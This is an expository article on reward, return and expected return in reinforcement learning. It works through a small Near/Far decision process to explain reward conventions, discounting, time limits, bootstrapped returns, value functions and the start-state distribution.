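# Reward, return and expected return in reinforcement learning

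## Reward: the number given at each step of a decision process

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numbers that score the results. Its best-known successes are in games such as Go, chess and poker. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* adds cooling data centres and fine-tuning large language models. The word "reinforcement" comes from experiments on animals. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, an introduction to the field, explains it as an event that follows a response and makes the animal more likely to respond the same way next time.

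A reward is the number given at one step. A return is the total of the rewards along one run of the program, and an expected return is the average return over all the runs that might occur. A program may receive zero reward at almost every step and still end with a high return, and the return from one lucky run may be poor evidence of the expected return.

### The decision process

The agent is the part of the system that learns and makes choices. Everything else is its environment. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which is a description of the situation, and picks an action from those available in that state. One step later, it receives a number, called the reward, and a new state.

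The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy can be deterministic, always choosing the same action in a given state, or partly random. Following a policy for a while produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states, actions and rewards. Many tasks divide naturally into separate attempts, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. An episode is the trajectory of one such attempt, from its start state to its end.

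Several parts of a decision process can depend on chance, so we need two ideas from probability. A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on chance, such as the number a die will show when thrown. Its expectation is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. If a ticket pays 10 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, the expectation of its payout is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

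Together, these pieces make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, describes the environment completely with one function, p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r when the present state is s and the action is a. "Markov" means that once the present state and action are known, the earlier history must add no information about what comes next. The chapter treats this as a requirement on the state, not on the world, so the state has to include anything from the past that makes a difference to the future.

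In the example used throughout, each episode starts in one of two states, Near or Far, and the agent chooses between two actions. "Take" gives a reward of 4 and ends the episode. "Wait" gives two rewards of 0, then a last reward of either 10 or 0. The last reward is 10 with probability 0.8 if the episode started in Near and 0.1 if it started in Far.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
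| Near | take | 4 | End |
| Near | wait | 0 | Near-1 |
| Near-1 | wait | 0 | Near-2 |
| Near-2 | wait | 10 with probability 0.8, otherwise 0 | End |
| Far | take | 4 | End |
| Far | wait | 0 | Far-1 |
| Far-1 | wait | 0 | Far-2 |
| Far-2 | wait | 10 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | End |

The agent has a choice only in Near and Far. In the four in-between states, it can only wait. Replacing these four with one or two "waiting" states would break the Markov property, because the chance of getting the 10 depends on where the episode began, and the state must include that information.

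Suppose an episode starts in Near, where the policy waits with probability 0.5. One possible trajectory is Near, wait, 0, Near-1, wait, 0, Near-2, wait, 10, End. The next two steps are certain, and the last gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.8, so the trajectory has probability 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. A different policy would change only the 0.5 in this product.

### Reward function, received reward, expected reward

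A reward is the single number that the agent receives for one step, where a step consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. The state and action can each contain any number of values. In the textbook chapter's example of a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that makes useful chemicals, the state is a list of sensor readings and the action is a pair of targets for temperature and stirring, but the reward is still one number. A designer who cares about several things therefore has to combine them, for instance with a weighted sum, as Barto suggests.

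Even for one step, "the reward" can mean three things. In the example's last step of waiting, from Near-2, the received reward is what the agent gets on a given occasion, either 10 or 0. The expected reward is the average over occasions, which is 8. The reward function is the rule that links steps to rewards. The expected reward of 8 is a property of the environment, and it won't appear in a log of received rewards because no agent in this example ever receives 8.

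The textbook also has an example of this, a robot that collects empty cans and runs on a battery. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can it finds during a search, and −3 if the battery dies and someone has to rescue it. The table of the robot's environment lists r_search as the reward for a successful search, but r_search is the expected number of cans, and the robot finds a whole number of them on any actual search. If the battery is low, r_search is 2, and the battery survives a search with probability 0.9, then the expected reward for searching is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.5. This averages over whether the battery survives, and the 2 in the calculation is already an average number of cans.

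Authors differ on what a reward function takes as its input. The common form with the most inputs is R(s, a, s′), which depends on the state, the action and the next state. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) uses this form with a deterministic reward, so the same s, a and s′ always give the same reward. In *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), the environment draws the reward from a probability distribution that depends on s, a and s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the average of that distribution.

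In the example, waiting in Near-2 leads to End whether the agent gets 10 or 0. No fixed rule can produce both rewards from the same state, action and next state. Murphy's convention can still be used, and R(Near-2, wait, End) is 8. To keep the fixed rule, one has to split End into two final states, Prize and Nothing. Then R(Near-2, wait, Prize) is 10 and R(Near-2, wait, Nothing) is 0. Both versions describe the same problem, but they give different values of R for the same step.

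The shorter form, R(s, a), averages over next states as well:

r(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′), with the sum running over every possible next state s′.

With the split ending, this gives r(Near-2, wait) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The short form doesn't show which outcome occurred, so it can't describe what happened in one episode. It can still be used to compute the average of a total, because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations.

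The shortest form is R(s), a reward that depends only on the state. It cannot describe the example with the current states, because the agent leaves Near with 4 if it takes and 0 if it waits. The designer can fix this by assigning rewards to the states the agent enters and adding states where needed, so that Taken is worth 4, Prize is worth 10, and every other state is worth 0. All three forms can express the same task if the designer can add states. If the states are fixed in advance, R(s) can express less than R(s, a, s′). The notation R(s) is also ambiguous, because s could be the state the agent has left or the one it has entered.

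### Two ways of counting time

A related ambiguity is whether the reward for an action taken at time t should have the subscript t or t + 1. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* writes R_{t+1} because the environment determines the reward and the next state together, so they should share an index. Barto also writes R_{t+1}. Murphy writes r_t, which gives the reward the same index as the action that led to it. The textbook calls it unfortunate that both conventions are widely used.

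For the trajectory from Near that ends in the prize, the two look like this.

| Step | State | Action | Reward received | Textbook's symbol | Murphy's symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near | wait | 0 | R₁ | r₀ |
| 1 | Near-1 | wait | 0 | R₂ | r₁ |
| 2 | Near-2 | wait | 10 | R₃ | r₂ |

The episode is the same in both columns, but "the reward at time 2" is 0 in one and 10 in the other. Knox and colleagues use another variant, numbering time steps from 1, so that a trajectory with T states has T − 1 rewards. Someone who copies a formula from one source and a program from another can easily credit an action with the reward for the action before it. The simplest way to avoid this mistake is to write out the first two steps by hand and see which action each reward follows.

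### Why the next reward is a poor guide

Suppose an agent always picks the action with the higher immediate reward. In both Near and Far, taking gives an immediate reward of 4 and waiting gives 0, so the agent takes. This happens to be right in Far, where waiting would eventually bring only 1 on average, but in Near waiting would bring 8 on average, twice what the agent gets by taking.

This difference does not appear in the first step's rewards, which are the same for Near and Far. Barto describes considering only the next reward as an extreme setting of the discount factor, a number that reduces the weight of later rewards. When it is zero, only the next reward counts. He warns that an agent with this setting can lose access to future rewards and so end with a lower total.

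The example also shows why learning from rewards is hard. The agent receives the 10 at Near-2, where it has no choice to make. The decision that led to the 10 came two steps earlier and received a 0. Working out which decisions deserve credit for a later success is called the credit-assignment problem, a name Barto traces to Marvin Minsky's 1961 work. The reward is little help with this problem because it evaluates the action the agent took but doesn't show whether another action would have been better.

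If an episode lasts a single step, its return, the total of its rewards, equals its one reward. Researchers call the simplest such problem a multi-armed bandit, after a row of slot machines with different payout rates. Murphy gives online advertising as a practical example. The state describes the web page a visitor is looking at, the action is the choice of an advertisement, and the expected reward is the chance of a click. Since the choice doesn't affect which page comes next, the best advertisement for this page is the one with the highest expected reward.

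When a trajectory has more than one step, its total reward and its last reward are different quantities, though they may be equal by coincidence. The trajectory from Near to the prize has a total of 10 and a last reward of 10 only because its other rewards are zero. If each of the two empty steps gave a reward of −2 instead, the last reward would still be 10, but the total would be 6.

### Who computes the reward

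In the textbook diagram, an arrow marked "reward" runs from the environment to the agent. One objection to taking this literally is that an agent receives only observations, such as pixels from a camera or a temperature from a thermometer, and has to score them itself.

In the opening diagram of Murphy's overview, the agent computes rewards by comparing its internal state with its goal. A few pages later, in discussing Markov decision processes, Murphy instead assumes that the environment, "as opposed to the agent", sends out the reward signal.

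*Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the computation of reward in the environment, even though natural and artificial learners presumably compute their rewards inside their own bodies. The chapter draws the line between agent and environment by control rather than location, so anything the agent cannot change at will is part of the environment, including a robot's own motors and sensors. The computation of reward has to be outside the agent's control because it defines the task, and an agent that could set its own reward to any number would have no task left. The agent may still know the exact formula for its rewards and find the problem hard, just as a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

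Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call the usual picture, in which rewards come from the agent's environment, "seriously misleading" for anyone who wants to relate reinforcement learning to animal reward systems. An animal generates its reward signals within itself, for example in its dopamine system. Their diagram therefore divides the environment into an outer part, which is the world around the animal, and an inner part, which is everything in the animal's body and brain except the agent. The inner environment contains the critic, the part that produces the rewards, so the agent is smaller than the whole animal.

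This account is closer to the textbook's than it sounds, because both place the critic outside the part that makes the decisions. The disagreement is largely about what "agent" means, and it mostly disappears once an author says whether the word refers to the whole animal or machine or only to the component that chooses. There is still the question of where the reward rule comes from, which is evolution for animals and usually a designer for machines. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats it as the ordinary situation in practice that a designer has a purpose, a separate learning agent is meant to pursue it, and the reward is a function of what the designer observes.

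Rewards need not match the designer's purpose at every step. Singh and colleagues showed this with a simulated creature on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The creature gained a point of fitness for each time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned it no fitness, but it could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, which assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. For each function, they ran a standard learning algorithm for a lifetime of 75,000 steps and counted the creature's fitness points.

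The reward function that produced the most fitness penalised thirst, although the fitness measure did not include thirst. It gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way. Fitness was highest when the two rewards differed by 0.04. Some reward functions made the absence of thirst so attractive that the creature did not eat often enough.

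Some of this advantage comes from the learning algorithm rather than the task. Singh and colleagues suspect that the simplest fitness-based rewards did badly because they contained no negative numbers, which this algorithm could have used to explore more widely at the start. Different rewards might work better with another algorithm or a much longer lifetime. Sorg, Singh and Lewis build on this point in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They treat the choice of the agent's rewards as an optimisation problem and judge the rewards by how well they serve the designer's goals.

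A faulty sensor or a software bug can also make the received reward differ from the true one, a problem that Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues study in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Suppose the sensor in the running example misreads the payment for taking and reports 40 where the designer intended 4. The agent has no access to the 4, so it learns from the 40 and will take in Near as well as in Far. The received reward can therefore differ from the designer's rule through either chance or error. Averaging over many occasions evens out chance differences, but if the sensor always reports 40, the average is 40 too.

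### Names in other fields

Other disciplines study the same kind of problem but use different terms. Knox and colleagues compare these terms, and the table here adds the averages they discuss in their text.

| Field | One step | One trajectory | Average over trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | reward | return | expected return |
| Motion planning and control theory | cost, with the sign reversed | cost, with the sign reversed | cost, with the sign reversed |
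| Utility theory | no listed name | utility | expected utility |
| Evolutionary algorithms | no listed name | fitness | fitness |
| Optimisation | no listed name | objective | objective |

"Cost" can refer to any of the three columns, with the sign reversed, so a reward of −3 is a cost of 3 and the aim is to minimize it. Control theorists also call the agent the controller and the environment the plant. Singh and colleagues use "fitness" for the score of one history of the creature's life, but in evolutionary algorithms it can be the mean over a handful of sampled trajectories, which is only an estimate of the true average. Knox notes that "objective function" more precisely means the average, not the score of a single trajectory.

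Reinforcement learning, like motion planning and control theory, computes a trajectory's score from separate numbers for its steps. Utility theory and evolutionary algorithms score whole outcomes, so they have no equivalent of the reward for a single step.

Within reinforcement learning, "reward" often means the number given at a single step, the total, or the average. Murphy, for example, calls a discounted total the "reward-to-go" and, in a worked example, an "expected discounted reward". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists "confusing reward with value" first among practical pitfalls, where value means the expected return from a given state.

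## Return: the total along one trajectory

The simplest kind of return counts every reward along the trajectory at full weight. If the last reward of an episode is R_T, the undiscounted return from time t onward is

G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + … + R_T.

The return covers the whole episode when t = 0. If t is later, it leaves out the rewards the agent has already received, which its next action can't change. A partial return covers only a segment of the trajectory, so it may leave out rewards at both ends.

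These totals can differ greatly for the same episode. In the variant of the example where each waiting step gives −2, the rewards on the way to the prize are −2, −2 and 10. The return is 6 for the whole episode, 8 from time 1 onward and 10 from time 2 onward. The partial return of the first two steps is −4, so someone who saw only those steps would think the episode was going badly.

A return is the sum of the rewards that the agent received along one trajectory. Murphy instead calls it a "sum of expected rewards". Read literally, that would mean every wait from Near in the original example has a return of 8, but the return of any actual wait is either 10 or 0.

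### Discounting and the recursion

The discounted return multiplies each reward by the discount factor γ once for each step of delay:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The first reward is not discounted. With γ = 0.9, the rewards 0, 0 and 10 give a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The 10 is multiplied by γ² rather than γ³ because the third reward arrives two steps after the first. A failed wait has a return of 0, and taking has a return of 4 whatever γ is.

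Every term after the first contains a γ, and factoring it out gives

G_t = R_{t+1} + γ(R_{t+2} + γR_{t+3} + …) = R_{t+1} + γG_{t+1}.

The return after the last step is 0, so a program can compute the returns of a finished episode by working backwards from the end. In the successful wait, G₂ is 10, G₁ is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and G₀ is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The recursion holds on every trajectory and involves no averaging.

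With discounting, a partial return also depends on where the delay is counted from. For the last two rewards of the costly wait, −2 and 10, counting from the start of the segment gives −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7. Counting from the start of the episode gives 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. The second method shrinks the returns of late segments, so a good late segment can have a lower return than a mediocre early one.

### Why the infinite sum is finite

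A program that controls a building's temperature may run indefinitely. If it receives a reward of 1 at every step, its undiscounted return grows without limit. The return of a program that receives 2 at every step also grows without limit, so we can't use the two infinite totals to tell that the second program is doing better.

Discounting solves this if the rewards are bounded, meaning no reward is further from zero than some number M. The return is then no further from zero than M(1 + γ + γ² + …). The first n terms in the brackets add up to (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), because multiplying them by 1 − γ cancels everything except 1 and −γⁿ. For γ below 1, γⁿ shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the sum approaches 1/(1 − γ) and the return can't exceed M/(1 − γ) in size. With γ = 0.9, a constant reward of 1 gives a return of 10, and a constant reward of 2 gives a return of 20.

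The bound on rewards also matters, because if the reward doubled at each step, the discounted terms would still grow by a factor of 1.8 per step with γ = 0.9.

Barto describes discounting as mathematically the simplest way to handle interactions of unlimited length, and he allows γ = 1 when every trial has a finite number of steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual way to make one formula cover both cases, which is to treat the end of an episode as entry into a state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward forever. These zero rewards don't change the return.

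### The same rewards with another γ

A successful wait has a return of 10γ², and taking has a return of 4. The successful wait therefore has the higher return only if γ is greater than √0.4, or about 0.63.

| γ | Return of the successful wait | Return of taking | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 | take |
| 0.6 | 3.6 | 4 | take |
| 0.7 | 4.9 | 4 | wait |
| 0.9 | 8.1 | 4 | wait |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | wait |

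The rewards are the same in every row, so a list of rewards without a γ doesn't settle which trajectory is better. (The table assumes that the wait succeeds. Averaging in the failures raises the threshold.)

People often use discounting to encourage speed. In Murphy's example, a reward of 1 with γ = 0.99 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. But discounting also gives an agent a reason to delay a penalty it can't avoid. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of −10 counts as only −8.1 after two steps.

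### Effective horizon and the length of a step

Researchers often summarise γ by its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still count towards the return. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has a weight of 0.35, and if the rewards are constant, those after the tenth make up 35% of the return. Some planning programs, however, use the horizon as a cut-off. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) give the example of UCT, which searches a tree of possible futures and usually looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead.

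The horizon in seconds is the horizon in steps multiplied by the length of a step. Murphy calculates that γ = 0.95 with steps of 0.1 seconds gives a horizon of 2 seconds. If an engineer runs a robot's controller twice as fast without changing γ, the horizon falls to 1 second. To keep the same discounting per second, the new γ must be the square root of the old one, about 0.975. In general, if the new step is c times as long as the old one, the new discount factor should be γ to the power c.

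This can reverse a decision. Suppose that each step in the example lasts one second, so the 10 arrives two seconds later than the 4 would. With γ = 0.7, a successful wait has a return of 4.9, which is more than the 4 from taking. With half-second steps and the same γ, the delay is four steps and the return falls to 0.7⁴ × 10 ≈ 2.4, so taking is better. A reward that the agent receives at every step, such as 1 for staying upright, also needs to be halved, or the agent will collect twice as much over the same two seconds.

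### Does γ belong to the task?

Researchers disagree about whether γ is part of the task or a setting of the learning program. In the table above, changing γ changed which trajectory was better, which supports the first view. The 2025 thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* also holds that γ should ideally come from the task.

Murphy offers an interpretation of 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, which would make γ a fact about the world. Suppose an agent has a 0.9 chance of surviving each of the two steps it waits, and is certain to get the prize of 10 if it survives both. It gets the prize with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so its average undiscounted total is 8.1. This equals the discounted return, with γ = 0.9, from waiting without that risk.

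A single γ corresponds to a constant, known risk that the episode ends at each step. If the chance of surviving a step is either 0.9 or 0.5 throughout the episode, and both are equally likely, the chance of surviving one step is 0.7, two steps 0.53, and three steps about 0.43. No fixed γ gives these weights, because they fall by 30% at the first step, 24% at the second and 19% at the third. The decline slows because an episode that has lasted a while is more likely to be one with a low risk. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) connects discounting with such risks and points out that humans and animals often discount hyperbolically, with a decline that flattens for long delays.

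The case for treating γ as a setting comes mostly from deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to estimate returns or choose actions. The same thesis that states γ should ideally come from the task also reports that a γ below 1 generally makes deep learning methods much more stable, even if the objective has no discounting. In the experiments in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), raising γ during training could improve learning. The agent learned about short-term rewards first and gave delayed ones more weight later.

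A larger γ can improve long-horizon planning but make learning less stable. This happened in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), where an agent learned to adjust the settings of a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, while the algorithm ran. None of these researchers thought that changing γ changed the task.

Using separate symbols for two discount factors removes much of the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues distinguish an evaluation discount factor, used in judging a policy, from a guidance discount factor, which the planning program uses to find the policy. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also defines a separate evaluation discount factor. An experiment can show which guidance discount works best only after someone has chosen the evaluation discount, and that choice depends on how much delay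 matters to the designer.

### Why a shorter horizon can give a better policy

With a perfect model of the environment and unlimited computing time, planning with a discount other than the evaluation discount cannot improve the policy. Jiang and colleagues found that when an agent has to estimate the model from limited data, a smaller guidance discount can give a better policy, even when the policy is judged by the larger evaluation discount.

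The running example shows why. Suppose the designer cares about the undiscounted total, so the evaluation discount is 1. The agent has seen two waits from Far, and by luck one of them gave a reward of 10. It estimates that waiting there brings 5 on average, but the true average is 1, so with γ = 1 it waits when it should take the 4. With γ = 0.8, the estimate shrinks to 0.64 × 5 = 3.2, so the agent takes the 4. If it correctly estimates that waiting at Near brings 8, it still waits there, because 0.64 × 8 = 5.12 is more than 4.

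The smaller γ could also cause a mistake. If one of two waits from Near had earned a reward, the agent would also estimate 5 there and wrongly take. A short horizon reduces the influence of distant predictions whether they are right or wrong.

Jiang and colleagues prove a bound with these two effects in it. Their planning loss compares the best policy with the one the agent planned. It evaluates both in the true environment with the evaluation discount γ_eval, and takes the largest difference over all states. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max and the agent knows the reward function, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

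loss ≤ R_max(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2|S||A|N / δ) / 2n).

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state. N is the number of policies that could be optimal for some environment with the same rewards when the planner uses γ. At γ = 0, N is 1 unless there are ties, because the best policy picks the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. N never falls as γ rises, so a planner with a larger γ has more policies to choose from and is more likely to pick one that looks good only in its data.

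The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning, and it is zero when γ equals γ_eval. The second term is the loss from an inaccurate model, and it grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The bound explains the direction of the effect better than its size. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the first term alone is 90R_max, although no policy can lose more than 100R_max.

The experiments are therefore better evidence that the effect matters. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision processes with ten states and two actions, fixed γ_eval at 0.99, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 trajectories of ten random actions each. The best guidance discount could be well below 0.99, and it tended to rise as the planner got more data. The problems were tiny, and the planner built an explicit model. Deep learning methods that are also more stable with a lower γ often have no such model,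 so the cause may be different.

### Average reward and differential return

For tasks that could go on forever, Murphy replaces the sum of rewards with the average reward per step. This is the limit of (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_n)/n as n grows, and it needs no discount factor γ.

Suppose the example restarts in Near as soon as it ends, and waiting always succeeds. An agent that always takes gets 4 at every step. An agent that always waits gets 10 every three steps, an average of about 3.33 per step. Taking is now better, although in a single episode at γ = 0.9 the successful wait had more than twice the return of taking. In the three steps the waiting agent needs to get 10, it could have taken three times and gotten 12.

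The average ignores anything that happens only for a limited time. An agent that loses 1,000 at the start and then gets 4 forever has the same average reward as one that gets 4 from the start. To compare starting points, one can use the differential return, which subtracts the average reward, written r̄, from each reward before adding:

G_t = (R_{t+1} − r̄) + (R_{t+2} − r̄) + (R_{t+3} − r̄) + …

For the agent that always waits, the terms from Near are −3.33, −3.33 and 6.67, repeating. The running total cycles through −3.33, −6.67 and 0 and never converges. The usual remedy is to average the running totals, which gives −3.33 from Near, 0 from Near-1 and 3.33 from Near-2. Each step closer to the prize raises this average by 3.33, the average reward per step. A differential return of 0 means that the starting point is average for this policy, not that the agent receives nothing.

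### Stopping at a time limit

An episode terminates when the agent reaches a terminal state, after which there are no more rewards. It is truncated when a time limit stops it even though the task could have continued. If a program records both termination and truncation as "done", its data won't show which one occurred.

Suppose the designer of the running example stops every training episode after two steps to save time. An agent that waits from Near receives two rewards of 0 and is in Near-2 when the episode stops. If the program treats this as termination, the return of waiting is 0 and the agent learns to take the 4. But the return from Near-2 averages 8, so waiting is worth 0.81 × 8 = 6.48 at γ = 0.9 and is the better action.

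The remedy is to add a predicted value in place of the later rewards that the agent hasn't observed, which is called bootstrapping. Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping whenever an episode stops for a reason outside the task, and adding nothing at a true terminal state. But the agent needs experience of the later states to learn their values. If every episode started in Near or Far and stopped after two steps, the agent would never see the last reward and couldn't learn that Near-2 is worth 8. Pardo and colleagues suggest varying the starting states so that the agent also experiences the later ones.

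Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, as in a game that lasts exactly 60 minutes. Adding a prediction of rewards after the limit would then be a mistake, because there won't be any. The agent needs to know how much time is left, since the best action in the same situation can differ early and late in the game.

Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has two states, A and B. In A, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, where each further step gives −1. With a limit of three steps, jumping at the first step gives a return of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, jumping at the second gives 0, and jumping at the third gives 1. An agent that can't see the time can't distinguish one step in A from another, so it can't wait for the last one. The state has to include the remaining time for the same reason that the in-between states of the running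 example have to record where the episode began.

They also built a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and a reward of 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gave a reward of -1, and training episodes lasted at most three steps. An agent that could see the remaining time learned to stay put when it couldn't reach a goal in time. An agent that bootstrapped at the time limit learned to head for the 50 from anywhere, which is right if the limit exists only in training. The standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it didn't have enough time to get there.

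The same difference appeared in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. When episodes were limited to 300 steps and the agent could observe the time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which is a good policy only if the episode stops there. With bootstrapping at the limit, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

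*Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the same correction in other simulated walkers, especially Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more easily. It adds that researchers often overlook or don't document how episodes end.

### Returns that include predictions

Bootstrapping is useful even when nothing cuts the episode short. An agent may want to learn before the episode is over, or to avoid relying on one lucky or unlucky ending. The n-step return uses n observed rewards and then a prediction:

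G_{t:t+n} = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + … + γⁿ⁻¹R_{t+n} + γⁿV(S_{t+n}).

V(S_{t+n}) is the agent's current estimate of the value of the state it reaches after n steps. If the episode ends within n steps, no estimate is needed and the n-step return equals the ordinary return.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent currently estimates the values of Near-1 and Near-2 as 5 and 6, below their true values of 7.2 and 8. The table gives the n-step returns from Near for a wait that succeeds and one that fails.

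| Rewards observed | Calculation | Successful wait | Failed wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 6 | 4.86 | 4.86 |
| 3 | 0 + 0 + 0.81 × last reward | 8.1 | 0 |

The true average for waiting from Near is 6.48. The one-step and two-step returns are the same for both episodes, so luck at the end doesn't affect them, but they include the errors in the agent's estimates. The three-step return contains no estimates and depends entirely on whether the prize came.

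The λ-return avoids choosing a single n by averaging all of them. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls the weights. For an episode that ends at time T,

G_t^λ = (1 − λ)(G_{t:t+1} + λG_{t:t+2} + … + λ^{T−t−2}G_{t:T−1}) + λ^{T−t−1}G_t.

With λ = 0.5, the three rows of the table get weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The λ-return is 5.49 for the successful wait and about 3.47 for the failed one, which are much closer together than the actual returns of 8.1 and 0. The λ-return equals the one-step return when λ is 0 and the ordinary return when λ is 1. Generalized advantage estimation, which is common in deep reinforcement learning programs, uses the same kind of weighted average, as Pardo and colleagues explain.

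Both γ and λ reduce the influence of distant rewards on what the agent learns, so they are easy to confuse. Changing γ changes the total that the agent is trying to estimate, while changing λ changes only how much of the estimate comes from observed rewards rather than predictions. If the predictions were exactly right, changing λ would not change the average estimate, but changing γ still would.

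## Expected return: the average over trajectories and start states

A return measures how good one trajectory is, but a designer usually has to choose between policies, and one policy can produce many trajectories. In the running example with γ = 0.9, an agent that waits from Near sometimes gets a return of 8.1 and sometimes 0. The expected return, written J, evaluates a policy by averaging the return over all the trajectories the policy could produce.

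The expected return averages over chance in the start state, the policy and the environment. Episodes may begin in different states, and the start-state distribution μ gives the probability of each one. The policy may pick its actions partly at random. The environment may respond to the same action in different ways, as when some waits end in 10 and others in 0.

### Value, action value and advantage

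If we fix the start state and average over the other two sources of chance, we get the value of that state:

V(s) = E[G₀ | S₀ = s].

Here E stands for the expectation and the vertical bar means "given that". If we also fix the first action, we get the action value:

Q(s, a) = E[G₀ | S₀ = s, A₀ = a].

After the first action, the agent goes back to following its policy, so V and Q both depend on the policy. When there is more than one policy, a subscript shows which one is meant, as in V_π.

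The value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action: V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a). The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the difference between one action's value and this average.

In the example, the action value of waiting is 6.48 from Near, as before, and 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 from Far. The action value of taking is 4 in both states. The table gives the other quantities for a policy that waits with probability 0.5 in either start state.

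| Start state | Q of waiting | Q of taking | V | Advantage of waiting | Advantage of taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 6.48 | 4 | 5.24 | 1.24 | −1.24 |
| Far | 0.81 | 4 | 2.405 | −1.595 | 1.595 |

If the agent switches to always waiting from Near, V(Near) rises to 6.48 and the advantage of waiting there falls to 0. Waiting is still worth 6.48, and its advantage has fallen only because the policy now always waits in that state.

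The expected return of 6.48, like the expected reward of 8 for the last step, is an average that no single run produces. Every return in this example is 8.1, 4 or 0. Descriptions in words can leave out the averaging. *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces the value function as "the discounted sum of future rewards", which describes the return, although its formula takes the expectation.

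### From values to J

The expected return J(π) is the expectation of G₀ when μ supplies the start state and the agent follows π. To express it through values, sort the possible trajectories by where they begin. A fraction μ(s) of episodes begin in s, and their average return is V(s), so

J(π) = Σ μ(s) E[G₀ | S₀ = s] = Σ μ(s) V(s).

If Near and Far are equally likely, the policy in the table above has J = 0.5 × 5.24 + 0.5 × 2.405, or about 3.82. Averaging the returns of all possible trajectories, weighted by their probabilities, gives the same answer.

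| Trajectory | Probability | Return | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, take | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| Near, wait, prize | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.62 |
| Near, wait, nothing | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Far, take | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| Far, wait, prize | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025 | 8.1 | 0.2025 |
| Far, wait, nothing | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225 | 0 | 0 |

The three factors in each probability are the three sources of chance, in the order start state, policy, environment. (Taking has only two factors because its outcome is certain.)

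### When the start-state distribution matters

An agent that sees where it starts should wait at Near and take at Far, for any μ under which both states can occur. If every episode began in Near, the choice at Far would have no effect on J, so a policy that waited in both states would also be optimal.

The same holds for any decision process with finitely many actions and a discount factor below 1. Agarwal and colleagues prove that some policy has the highest possible value from every start state at once, a result they trace to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s. Such a policy also maximises every weighted average of the values, so it has the highest J for every μ, though the value of J depends on μ.

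The proof assumes that the agent can make a separate choice in each state. Suppose instead that a broken sensor prevents it from telling Near from Far, and let p be the probability of Near. Always taking gives J = 4. Always waiting gives

J = 6.48p + 0.81(1 − p) = 0.81 + 5.67p,

which is more than 4 only if p is above 3.19/5.67, or about 0.563. Waiting some of the time doesn't help, because its J lies between the other two.

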